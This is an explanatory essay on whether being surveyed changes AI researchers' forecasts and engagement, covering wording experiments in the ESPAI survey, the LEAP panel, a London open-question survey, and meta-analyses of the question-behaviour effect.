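# Does being surveyed change AI researchers' forecasts and engagement?

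## What survey reactivity is and which AI surveys it could affect

Survey reactivity is any change in a person's views, interest or behaviour caused by being surveyed. Several groups regularly ask AI researchers when machines will match human workers and how likely the technology is to end in catastrophe, and governments cite the answers. A researcher who has never estimated the probability of human extinction has to give a number, and might then take the subject more seriously, read up on it, or give a different figure next time.

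Being surveyed could plausibly change AI researchers' forecasts and engagement, but nobody seems to have measured this directly. No known study has surveyed a random half of a group of AI researchers and then compared the two halves. The case for an effect has to rest on indirect evidence from experiments with question wording in AI surveys, follow-ups of researchers who were interviewed about AI risk, and controlled studies of other people.

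### Asked and unasked

The effect of a survey on one researcher is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is his state at some later moment, say six months after the survey, if someone surveyed him, and Y(0) is his state at the same moment if nobody did. His state can be a belief, such as the probability he gives to catastrophe, or something he has done, such as reading a paper on AI safety.

We can observe only one of the two outcomes for each researcher. If he answered the survey, we can't observe Y(0), his outcome without the survey, even by asking him more questions.

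Comparing a participant's views before and after a survey is a poor way to measure the survey's effect in AI, because new developments in the field can also change his views. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs one of the two surveys described below, opened a round of questions on 20 April 2026. It asked participants to forecast, among other things, how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete by the end of the year, on a benchmark kept by the evaluation group METR. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* records that METR added a new model to that benchmark on 8 May, while the round was still open. If a participant answered in April and held a different view in June, either the questions or the new model may have changed his mind.

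So the comparison has to be between people. An experimenter can toss a coin for each researcher, survey only those who get heads, and compare the two groups later. Any news reaches both groups alike, so the average difference between them estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0). If the surveyed group later puts the chance of catastrophe at 12% on average and the unsurveyed group at 9% (invented figures), the estimate is that being surveyed added three percentage points.

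Finding out what the unsurveyed group believes requires surveying it. Researchers therefore usually question the first group twice and the second group only once, on the later date. Both groups answer the same question with identical wording at that point, so the wording cannot explain a difference between them. Any difference is the after-effect of the first round, provided that the two groups drop out at similar rates. This problem mostly disappears for behaviour, because publications and signatures on open letters are public and an investigator can count them for people who never saw a questionnaire.

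One survey has already used something close to this coin toss, apparently without anyone intending an experiment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2022 edition of its survey went to a randomly selected half of the researchers who had published at two big conferences the year before. The other half could serve as a comparison group for checking whether the invited researchers went on to write more about AI safety. No such comparison seems to exist, and it would be a weak test because most people who get an invitation ignore it. With about 17% taking part, a three-point effect on those who answered would shrink to half a point between the invited and the uninvited.

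The survey may also affect AI researchers who were not asked to take it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the paper on the 2016 edition was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, so many people who never received the questionnaire will have read about the results. If reading about them has an effect of its own, comparing researchers who were asked with those who were not will understate the survey's total effect on the field.

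### Four things that are easy to confuse

Tomasz, an invented researcher, works on medical image segmentation and had a paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In October he receives a survey invitation and clicks on it.

On one page of the survey, Tomasz has to give the number of years until machines have an even chance of doing all human work. He types 20. If the software had assigned him the other version of the question, he would have seen "20 years" and had to give a probability, and he would have typed 30%. His view is equally vague in both cases, but the first answer puts the chance at 20 years at 50% and the second puts it at 30%. This is a *wording effect*, a difference in answers caused by how a question is put, whether or not any belief changes, and it may last only the minute it takes to answer.

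Later he has to give a probability that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. He has no figure ready, thinks about it and settles on 5%. In the spring a colleague brings the subject up at lunch and Tomasz says, "About one in twenty." Without the survey, he would have said that the whole thing was science fiction. This is a *lasting change of view*, and it counts as reactivity only because he would have said something different had he not been surveyed. If his new view also changes his answers in the next round of the same survey, survey researchers call this *panel conditioning*, which means any change in later answers caused by having taken earlier rounds. The term also covers changes in answers without a change in belief. Tomasz might answer differently in round two because he now understands the question, or because he remembers saying 5% and wants to look consistent.

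His habits could also change while his estimate stays the same. He might start opening the safety papers in his feed, or go to a workshop he would have skipped. A change in behaviour caused by being asked about that behaviour is called a *question-behaviour effect*, and a survey that only collects forecasts won't detect it.

Suppose that Tomasz deletes the email. He thinks long-range AI forecasts are silly and, if pressed, would put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand. If enough people like him do the same, the survey's median will be too high, even though nobody has changed their mind. This error is called *non-response bias*, and it arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who were invited but didn't answer. It concerns who ends up in the data, and it belongs in a discussion of reactivity mainly because both can make respondents look more worried than the field.

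Survey answers can vary widely with who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to a version of that extinction question from people who chose to attend an event at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, while AI researchers gave a median of 5% in the 2023 survey from which the organisers adapted the question. Self-selection is one likely reason for the gap. The paper also lists the difference in populations, an added word in the question, the use of answer bands instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. It cannot determine how much each factor contributed, so the gap is a reason to be careful when comparing groups, but it is not evidence about whether being surveyed changes people's answers.

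### ESPAI: new invitations each time

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Almost everything known about the survey's procedure comes from the people who run it, though they publish a good deal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues list its predecessors, which date back to 2009, in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. ESPAI itself has kept nearly the same questions over four editions.

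The dates that people quote from it come from two questions. One asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asks about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents are asked to judge feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is essential, such as jury service. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents place the two events decades apart even though they sound nearly the same, so the form of the question evidently has a large effect on the answers.

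The invitations go to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. These were at first the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal in 2023. The respondent counts below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The details of the 2024 fieldwork come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

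| Edition | Invited | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 |
| 2022 (June–August) | A random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 |
| 2023 (October) | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778, or 15% of working addresses |
| 2024 (December) | 2023 authors at the same six venues | 1,580, out of 2,052 replies (10%) after removal of people invited by mistake |

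AI Impacts keeps the invitation vague on purpose. In 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that researchers worried about AI would be no more likely to respond than others. It also ran a small trial in which it offered some invitees $50 (or a donation to charity) and others nothing. Those offered payment replied much more often, and AI Impacts then extended the offer to everyone. It also sent a pre-announcement and at least four reminders.

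To check for non-response bias, Grace and colleagues compared random samples of responders and non-responders. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. They saw no sign of strong bias in the results. That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because the check used public facts such as employer and citation count and could not compare opinions on extinction risk. AI Impacts provides better evidence: respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction risk as everyone else, so enthusiasts for the subject are not raising the median.

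Each respondent gets a random selection of questions. Most questions reach between 5% and 50% of participants, which keeps the median completion time to about 16 minutes and lets AI Impacts test different versions of a question on comparable people. This design is excellent for studying wording effects but much less helpful for studying reactivity, because it only randomizes which questions participants get, and everyone in the data got some.

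The content of those 16 minutes also matters. Nearly every participant in 2023 saw two questions about extinction or similarly severe outcomes. Some read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system will deliver exactly what people ask for rather than what they want, and then judged how important the problem was. Others assessed an argument that AI systems doing most research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold. Being surveyed can therefore include reading arguments for worrying about AI, and if the survey did change Tomasz, the cause might be the argument rather than the question.

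Being surveyed could have changed many participants' views, since few had already thought about the topics in depth. Only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI might arrive, and 10.3% to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought a lot or a great deal about the risk question gave a median of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, against 5% among those who had thought little. Thinking about the risk may raise people's estimates, in which case a survey that makes them think could do the same. But the difference could also arise entirely because people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject.

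### LEAP: the same people, about monthly

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), by contrast, surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel about monthly since June 2025 and plans to continue through 2028. Someone who answered every month for three years would complete 36 surveys.

The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Fewer than half are AI researchers in a sense close to ESPAI's. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

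LEAP also requires more of its participants than ESPAI does. They explain their forecasts in writing, and the first three rounds produced 1.7 million words of explanation. Many of the questions will have known answers in time, and the Institute plans to score the forecasts against them. Panellists who expect to be scored have a reason to look things up before the next round, so repeated surveying is more likely to change participants in LEAP than in ESPAI, possibly for the better.

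### Why the two are exposed to different effects

In a survey that invites a new sample each time, most respondents answer before any later effect of being surveyed has had time to develop. The main risks to ESPAI's published numbers are therefore wording effects and non-response bias. If the survey leads Tomasz to read about AI safety in November, that may matter a lot to him, and perhaps to his field, but it can't change the forecast he gave in October.

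The separation is imperfect. Grace and colleagues note that many researchers have taken an ESPAI before, and anyone who published at the six venues in both 2022 and 2023 should have been on the mailing list for the last two editions. Panel conditioning is possible among these returning respondents. The public data contain no names, so an outsider cannot identify them and compare them with the newcomers.

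From the second round on, every LEAP respondent has answered before, so any effect of the earlier questions on the panel carries over into the later forecasts. *Attrition*, the loss of participants between rounds, can also affect the results. If the sceptics find the exercise pointless and leave, the median shifts even if nobody revises a forecast. To separate these effects from the effect of real news, researchers could put the same questions in the same month to a *fresh sample*, people recruited in the same way as the panel but answering for the first time. ESPAI cannot serve as that sample because its questions, respondents and dates differ from LEAP's.

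## How a question shapes the forecast it receives

Survey researchers usually divide answering a question into steps. The respondent works out what the question means, recalls whatever seems relevant, forms a judgement and fits it to the answer format, which for a probability tends to mean picking a round number. A respondent asked how many papers he published last year answers mostly from memory, and the wording hardly matters. But if he is asked when machines will do every job better than people, he probably has no answer in memory. He puts one together from what occurs to him in that minute, much of which comes from the questionnaire.

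The best evidence that a question's wording shapes AI forecasts comes from ESPAI, which randomly assigned AI researchers different versions of its questions. These experiments record answers at a single sitting, so they measure the effects of wording, not lasting changes of view.

### Answering without a settled view

AI Impacts asks ESPAI respondents how much they have thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and explains what each of the five possible answers means. "Very little" means that the respondent can't remember thinking about it, "a little" that it has come up in conversation a few times, and "a moderate amount" that they read something about it now and again. The fourth answer, "a lot", is the first that means the respondent has their own views, and the fifth is for people with a particular interest in the subject.

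One in ten respondents chose the top level in 2023. Grace and colleagues put 621 people in the bottom two levels and 1,113 in the top two, which would mean that more than half of the respondents did not claim a view of their own. These counts are a rough guide at best, because the table they come from seems to contain an error. In that table, 71% of the people in the top two levels gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, which can hardly be true if the median for people who had thought more was 5%, as another table in the same paper shows.

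Respondents without a view still answered, and the median for extinction among those who had thought little about it was 5%, the same as everyone else's. This is a bit odd, because they could remember a few conversations on the subject at most and answered within a minute or so. Perhaps a general impression of AI is enough to lead a researcher to 5%, or perhaps people type 5% when something seems unlikely but they don't want to dismiss it. Both explanations fit the data.

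Respondents also seem to misread questions at times. Some of the date questions ask for the chance that a milestone will be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. An event that has happened within 10 years has also happened within 20, so the probability can't fall as the period gets longer. About 200 of 2,752 respondents gave probabilities that did fall. Some of them apparently thought they had to divide 100% among the three dates. Grace and colleagues excluded these answers. They had tested new questions in interviews with researchers and students before the survey, but this didn't prevent a fair number of misreadings.

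### Years or probabilities

The cleanest experiment concerns the date of HLMI. A randomly chosen half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI in 10, 20 and 40 years. (Other milestones use 50 years instead of 40 because of a mistake in an earlier edition, which the organisers kept for consistency.) Both groups are given the same definition of HLMI, so differing definitions can't explain any of the gap between their forecasts.

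Respondents asked for a date forecast HLMI sooner than those asked for a probability. In 2016, the median respondent asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving said in 40 years. AI Impacts reports that the median respondent asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave only 30%. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, found the same effect, with an aggregate forecast of 29 years among people asked for years and 46 among people asked for probabilities. In 2023, the figures were 17 and 34.

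The organisers calculated the "46" from respondents' answers. They fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three answers, average the curves, and read off the year in which the average crosses 50%. Suppose that Tomasz, the invented researcher from the previous section, gives 5%, 15% and 30% for the three dates. His 50% year then lies beyond the last date he considered, and the shape of the curve determines where. The fitting could therefore widen the gap, but it can't be the whole cause, because the 2016 medians come directly from what people typed and show a gap in the same direction.

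We don't know why people give earlier dates when asked for a year than when asked for a probability, and ESPAI doesn't test the possible explanations against each other. One of several plausible-sounding explanations is that a respondent who has to say when the chance of HLMI will reach 90% must picture it arriving, while one who has to say how likely something strange is to happen in ten years can always play safe with a low number.

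The change over time is more informative. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast dropped by 12 years both among people asked for years (29 to 17) and among people asked for probabilities (46 to 34). The two wordings produced forecasts 17 years apart in both editions, so the wording made no difference to the trend. The exact match must be partly luck, especially as the 2022 figures come from a preliminary post. Still, a survey can have a very large wording effect and measure change quite well if the organisers keep the wording the same.

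### A few words about extinction

Smaller changes of wording had smaller effects. In 2022, one random group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and its median answer was 5%. Another estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause it, and its median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Grace called the result weird and suggested that it might only reflect different people answering, since the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

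The larger 2023 sample had the same two medians and supports her suspicion. In it, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% for AI advances in general and 51% did for loss of control, so a difference of four percentage points doubled the median. Naming a cause may also make a catastrophe easier to imagine. A version of the question limited to the next 100 years had a median of 5%, with 41% giving at least 10%.

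Some changes to a question have no detectable effect. Also in 2023, respondents judged how much society should prioritise AI safety research after reading a list of examples of such research. For half of them, the list included an extra item about detecting and reducing bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' answers among 1,329 respondents (p = 0.56), although the extra item might have been expected to raise support among people who care about discrimination but dismiss concerns about extinction.

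### Tasks or occupations

The biggest gap in ESPAI is between forecasts for HLMI and forecasts for full automation of labour. Different random subsets of respondents made the two sets of forecasts. The figures below for the first three editions come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

| Edition | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
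|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If occupations consist of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation should then arrive no later than HLMI, but respondents in every edition put it at least half a century later. According to Portfolio, the organisers still don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording may each contribute.

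One difference in content is that only the HLMI question assumes science continues undisrupted. A respondent who fears a war or a collapse should therefore give a later date for full automation. But this can hardly explain the whole gap. Suppose the respondent sees a 20% chance of a disruption that ends AI progress for good. Their overall chance of full automation reaches 50% only when their chance assuming no disruption reaches 62.5%. The 2023 aggregate forecast for HLMI rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047. The curve flattens, so another 12.5 points would take longer than the same gain did earlier, but surely not 69 years.

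Another possible source is how respondents interpret the wording. Both questions ask about feasibility, yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the full-automation estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". That is a misreading, and a researcher hurrying through the survey could make the same mistake as analysts who write about it. The word "occupation" brings to mind employers, unions and licensing boards in a way that "task" doesn't.

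The order of the questions may also affect the forecast. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also had to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated and estimate when that would happen. Many chose jobs in computing, mathematics or science. Someone who has just predicted that mathematicians will be automated in 80 years can't sensibly predict full automation in 30. Respondents who got the HLMI question didn't have to think of the hardest task first.

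Definitions could explain some of the gap, and the order and wording of the questions probably explain much of it, but nobody knows how much. AI Impacts could easily find out by dropping the series of occupations, or adding the assumption about science, for a random half of the full-automation group.

Answers to another 2023 question further suggest that the late dates result from how respondents were asked. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues extended that rate in a straight line and got a median of 19 years to human level, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This is a weak check, because reaching human level in one research area is a much lower bar than reaching it at everything.

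### One in how many?

The largest reported wording effect on forecasts of AI risk comes from a study of the public. Karger and colleagues (2023) surveyed college graduates for a Forecasting Research Institute project. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, some respondents first read the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to give the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers to the ordinary question. A reduction of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

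This version changed both the examples and the answer format, so we can't tell from the result which of them mattered. Either could influence answers by setting a scale. A percentage box can make 1% feel like the smallest reasonable answer, while reading an example about lightning can make 1 in 300,000 feel normal.

Grace doubts that AI researchers would react like this. In the FAQ, she points out that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels he should enter a whole number, would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why he would type 5. Her argument about rounding is right for people who have a real guess. But a respondent who has barely considered the question has only a feeling that the outcome is unlikely, and the scale can still influence how he turns that feeling into a number, since 5 is a natural way to say "unlikely" between 0 and 100.

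Her argument is stronger for the high answers. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and they probably didn't all mean something below 1%. Someone who answers 50% thinks extinction is about as likely as not, and seeing a list of rare accidents probably wouldn't lower that answer to one in a million. However, stable high answers would do more to keep up the mean than the median. On the general question in 2023, 53% of respondents gave less than 10%. If all of them had answered one in a million under the other format and everyone else's answers had stayed the same, the median would also have been one in a million. In the 2024 edition, according to Portfolio, 51% gave at least 10% across the three versions of the question, so under the same assumptions the median would have stayed at 10%, but only narrowly.

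Grace also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who think a lot about AI risk should give lower estimates, since they will have already come across such examples. They give similar or somewhat higher ones. But they may think about AI risk because they were already worried about it, and someone can read about it for years without seeing the odds of a rare event such as being struck by lightning.

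Her remaining points are that the effect is extreme and, to her knowledge, has appeared only once, and that the lower answers might be no more reliable than the usual ones. Both are fair, but the second is about which question format gives more accurate answers, and a question can determine people's answers either way.

The same 2023 project also collected specialists' forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The AI experts' median was far above one in 20 million, which gives Grace some support, but these figures don't show what the experts would have answered after reading about lightning. A millionfold drop among AI researchers seems very unlikely, but a tenfold or hundredfold drop in the lower half of the answers is quite possible, and Grace and colleagues allow that a similar effect might apply to their participants.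 Testing this would require adding a fourth version of the question.

### Asking what worries researchers most

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers an open question instead of asking for probabilities: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers.

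The 3.4% for existential risk depends on how answers are categorised. Separate categories cover alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all of these to existential risk still gives a small total, at most 12%, since one answer can count in several categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the main coder, Karanam, acknowledges that the coding involved subjective judgement and says that the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story.

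For several reasons, the difference between the 3% figure and ESPAI's finding that around half of respondents see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar need not mean that one of the surveys is wrong.

The two surveys sampled different groups. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors who had posted papers to AI-related sections of arXiv, an open repository, between 2020 and early 2024. These included social scientists who study AI and people who apply it in other fields, whereas ESPAI invites authors from six leading venues. O'Donovan and colleagues also offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the survey. The 4% quoted by AI Impacts corresponds to the 4,260 whose answers they analysed. ESPAI's 15% for 2023 includes unfinished responses, so the fairer comparison is with 7.6%, which is still only half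 as high. Most people invited to either survey did not respond, so non-response bias could make the results differ in either direction.

More importantly, the questions measure different things. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which they see every day. ESPAI's own respondents seem to think this way. When they rated eleven scenarios in 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, according to Portfolio. Only 46% and 43% thought the same about two scenarios in which powerful AI systems go wrong. Respondents to the two surveys largely agree about which risks worry them most.

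The comparison does illustrate the retrieval step. An open question captures what comes to mind unprompted, and for most researchers that isn't extinction. All ESPAI respondents see extinction mentioned, and almost all give a number for it. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that it hides how diverse and uncertain their views are. The first objection has some force, but the second applies more to the headlines than to the data. Grace reported that in 2022, 25% of ESPAI respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance and 48% gave it at least 10%. The open question isn't neutral either, since someone with two serious worries has to drop one. The London questionnaire also contained lists of harms to tick, and any respondent who saw them before the open question would have had misinformation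 and cybercrime fresh in mind.

### Everyday risks first

ESPAI contains an experiment on question order that nobody seems to have analysed. Roughly half of the 2023 respondents, 1,345 people chosen at random, rated the eleven scenarios, which include misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, they did this before extinction had come up, even as an example. The others had not rated the scenarios when they reached the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, which gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

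The order of the questions might raise or lower the forecast. Someone who has just rated a list of familiar problems might find extinction far-fetched by comparison, or might be in a gloomier mood. The list also includes a less familiar problem, powerful AI systems with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe.

Grace and colleagues report no comparison of the two halves, though one would be useful. With about 1,350 people in each half, a difference of five percentage points in the share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome would probably be detectable. The anonymised data are public, and AI Impacts announced an open-source codebase for them in December 2024, so an outsider could make the comparison in an afternoon.

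### Two researchers who objected

Some researchers object to the risk questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explains why he declined to answer the 2023 questions after reading them. He argues that their framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Some questions tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis, and notes that they don't have to back up their predictions.

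Dietterich is right that the assumption is controversial. In the London survey, 24% of researchers disagreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and another 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. ESPAI allows a rough check on whether the assumption inflates the answers, because its question about long-run impact includes the assumption and its three extinction questions don't. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome when the question included the assumption, and between 41% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment when it didn't. So there is no sign that the assumption raises the estimates. The check is rough because respondents answered the extinction question later, with HLMI already on their minds, and because they had to spread 100% over five outcomes in the long-run question.

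Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey dwells on human extinction without specifying a mechanism, and that such vague scenarios distract people from urgent current problems. The version about loss of control partly specifies a mechanism and had a higher median, so more detail would not necessarily lower the estimates.

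Grace replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers regard existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. That is a good reason to include the question, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's charge that asking spreads the worry. His charge is about survey reactivity, and testing it requires evidence about what respondents think afterwards. The effect could also go the other way. Van Erven apparently came out of the survey disliking such questions, though he may well have disliked them before. Dietterich's refusal is an example of non-response, and he isn't alone. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why. Twelve used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

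### Whether the effect outlasts the survey

It is well established that the wording of the question moves the answer by 17 years, but it doesn't follow that the survey changes what researchers believe. Large wording effects suggest that many respondents have no firm view. Such a respondent might adopt the first number he produces and repeat it for years, or he might soon forget it and come up with a new one the next time somebody asks. The gap between 29 and 46 years would be the same in both cases.

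To separate these possibilities, someone would have to survey both groups again some months later with a single wording, such as the one that asks for a probability. If the people who first named years now gave higher probabilities than the people who gave probabilities both times, the first wording would have had a lasting effect. If the two groups gave the same answers, the effect would have worn off. Even a lasting difference would show only that the two wordings affect later answers differently, not how being asked at all affects them.

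In the 2022 ESPAI, AI Impacts gave returning participants questions they had already answered in earlier surveys. This is useful for tracking how individuals change, but it can't show why an answer stays the same. A participant who gives the same answer to the same question may remember his old number, or he may have forgotten it and arrived at it again because of how the question was worded.

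## Whether being asked raises later interest and action

ESPAI's wording experiments had no control group of people who weren't asked. Psychologists, economists and health researchers have for decades run experiments that do have one, on topics such as voting, blood donation, dental floss and insurance, but none on AI forecasts. Most of these experiments measured what people did afterwards, which makes them tests of the question-behaviour effect, and most chose at random who would be asked. They therefore isolate the effect of asking better than any existing data on AI researchers, but it is hard to know how much of the result applies to AI researchers.

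### Will you vote?

This research began in 1980, when the psychologist Steven Sherman argued that people who mispredict their own behaviour may then change it to match the prediction, which erases the error. Suppose a student predicts that she would give up an afternoon for charity if asked, when she would actually have refused. If a charity calls a few days later, she is more likely to agree because she made that prediction.

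Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein applied the idea to shopping in 1993. Asking people whether they intend to buy something can make them more likely to buy it, which became known as the mere-measurement effect. Health researchers took up the idea later, often with striking results. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the effect with a study in which 26% of students who had been asked about exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14% of those who had not been asked.

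Around the 1984 American election, Anthony Greenwald and three co-authors asked some undergraduates to predict whether they would vote. *Do You Have a Voting Plan?* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2016) reports that turnout was 23 percentage points higher in that group than among those not asked.

Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the experiment with the same procedures and a sample nearly ten times as large, and found no evidence that asking people to predict whether they will vote raises turnout. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials (*Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*), the researchers telephoned registered voters in a New England town and asked only some of them for a prediction. The question made no difference among people who usually voted, people who rarely did,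 or those in between.

The replication's sample was ten times as large, which cuts the random error to about a third, so it should have detected an effect half as large as Greenwald's. It could easily have missed a rise of two or three points. The researchers suggest that the results may differ because Greenwald's subjects were undergraduates and theirs were ordinary voters. That is possible, since students also react more strongly in other experiments. But chance and selective publication also tend to produce a small first study with a huge effect, followed by a large one with none.

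### Pooling the experiments

Several teams have combined the results of these experiments. They express each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the average outcomes of the asked and unasked groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small.

Wood and colleagues pooled 116 tests, covering all kinds of behaviour, that asked people to state an intention or predict their own conduct. *The question-behavior effect* (Rodrigues, O'Brien and French, 2015) covered only randomised trials of health behaviour, but also included questions about attitudes and past behaviour. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updated that review with ten newer trials. The last column of the table uses a standard formula to convert each effect into a percentage, for an action that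 10% of people would take without being asked.

| Pooled set | Tests | Effect (95% interval) | 10% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all behaviours | 116 | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) | 15% |
| The same, adjusted for missing studies | 116, plus 18 imputed | 0.15 (0.08 to 0.21) | 13% |
| Rodrigues and colleagues, health | 33 | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) | 12% |
| Miles and colleagues, health | 43 | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) | 11% |
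| Of these, not preregistered | 37 | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 12% |
| Of these, preregistered | 6 | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 10% |

The effect is smaller where the evidence is stricter. The first row shows a larger effect than the health rows partly because Wood and colleagues accepted some non-randomised comparisons and many laboratory studies. They also included only published work that used a recognised name for the effect, which favours studies by researchers who were looking for it.

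All three reviews found signs of publication bias. Without it, the results of small studies should scatter evenly around those of large ones. Here the small studies found larger effects, which suggests that small studies with little or no effect were not published. Egger's test, which checks for this pattern, was significant in each review (p < 0.01 for Wood and colleagues, 0.01 for Rodrigues and colleagues and 0.02 for Miles and colleagues). The correction to 0.15 in the second row comes from filling in the studies that appear to be missing, so it relies on a guess about their results.

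Preregistration is a better safeguard, because researchers who announce a trial in advance can't leave it unpublished without a trace. The six preregistered trials, with 59,053 participants in total, found no effect. Two-thirds of the participants were in one trial, led by Ronan O'Carroll, of letters announcing bowel-cancer screening. About half of its 39,538 participants, aged 50 to 74, received a questionnaire with the letter. It asked, among other things, whether they intended to take the test and how much they might regret not taking it. Over the next six months, the questionnaire made no detectable difference to how many people took the test. Many people presumably never filled it in, which would have diluted any effect.

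Miles and colleagues still conclude that the effect is genuine, though small and inconsistent, noting that they also found it among the 22 studies with a low risk of bias (0.07). But their bias ratings assess how well a trial was run, and a well-run trial can still have been published only because it found an effect. The preregistered trials deserve more weight on this point. They are few and varied, covering topics from students' drinking to organ donation, so they don't rule out an effect in some settings. The true average for health behaviour is probably between 0 and 0.09.

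Any effects seem to fade. Rodrigues and colleagues found only a few studies that followed people for a year, and most no longer showed an effect by then. The exception was a study of blood donors, where the effect was still 0.08 after twelve months.

### Why a question might change what someone does

The size of the average effect matters less for AI researchers if we know why being asked raises later interest and action, because only some of the explanations apply to them.

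Asking about a subject may affect later behavior simply by bringing the subject to mind. Someone who has just said whether they will give blood has their opinion of giving blood fresh in mind, and acts on it when the donation van arrives. If so, trying to promote a cause by asking about it could backfire, because people who dislike the cause should do less for it afterwards. Some studies have found this. The effect should also fade as people forget the subject, and several questions should work better than one.

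The pooled results fit this only loosely. Effects were smaller after longer delays, but 91% of the laboratory studies measured behaviour immediately and only 4% of the field studies did, so the effect of delay is hard to separate from the effect of setting. The number of questions made no difference, although most studies asked just one. Wood and colleagues built an index that combined how favourable participants' attitudes were likely to be with how many participants had answered. The index was a barely significant predictor of effect size (p = 0.047), and was no longer significant once they controlled for other features of the studies.

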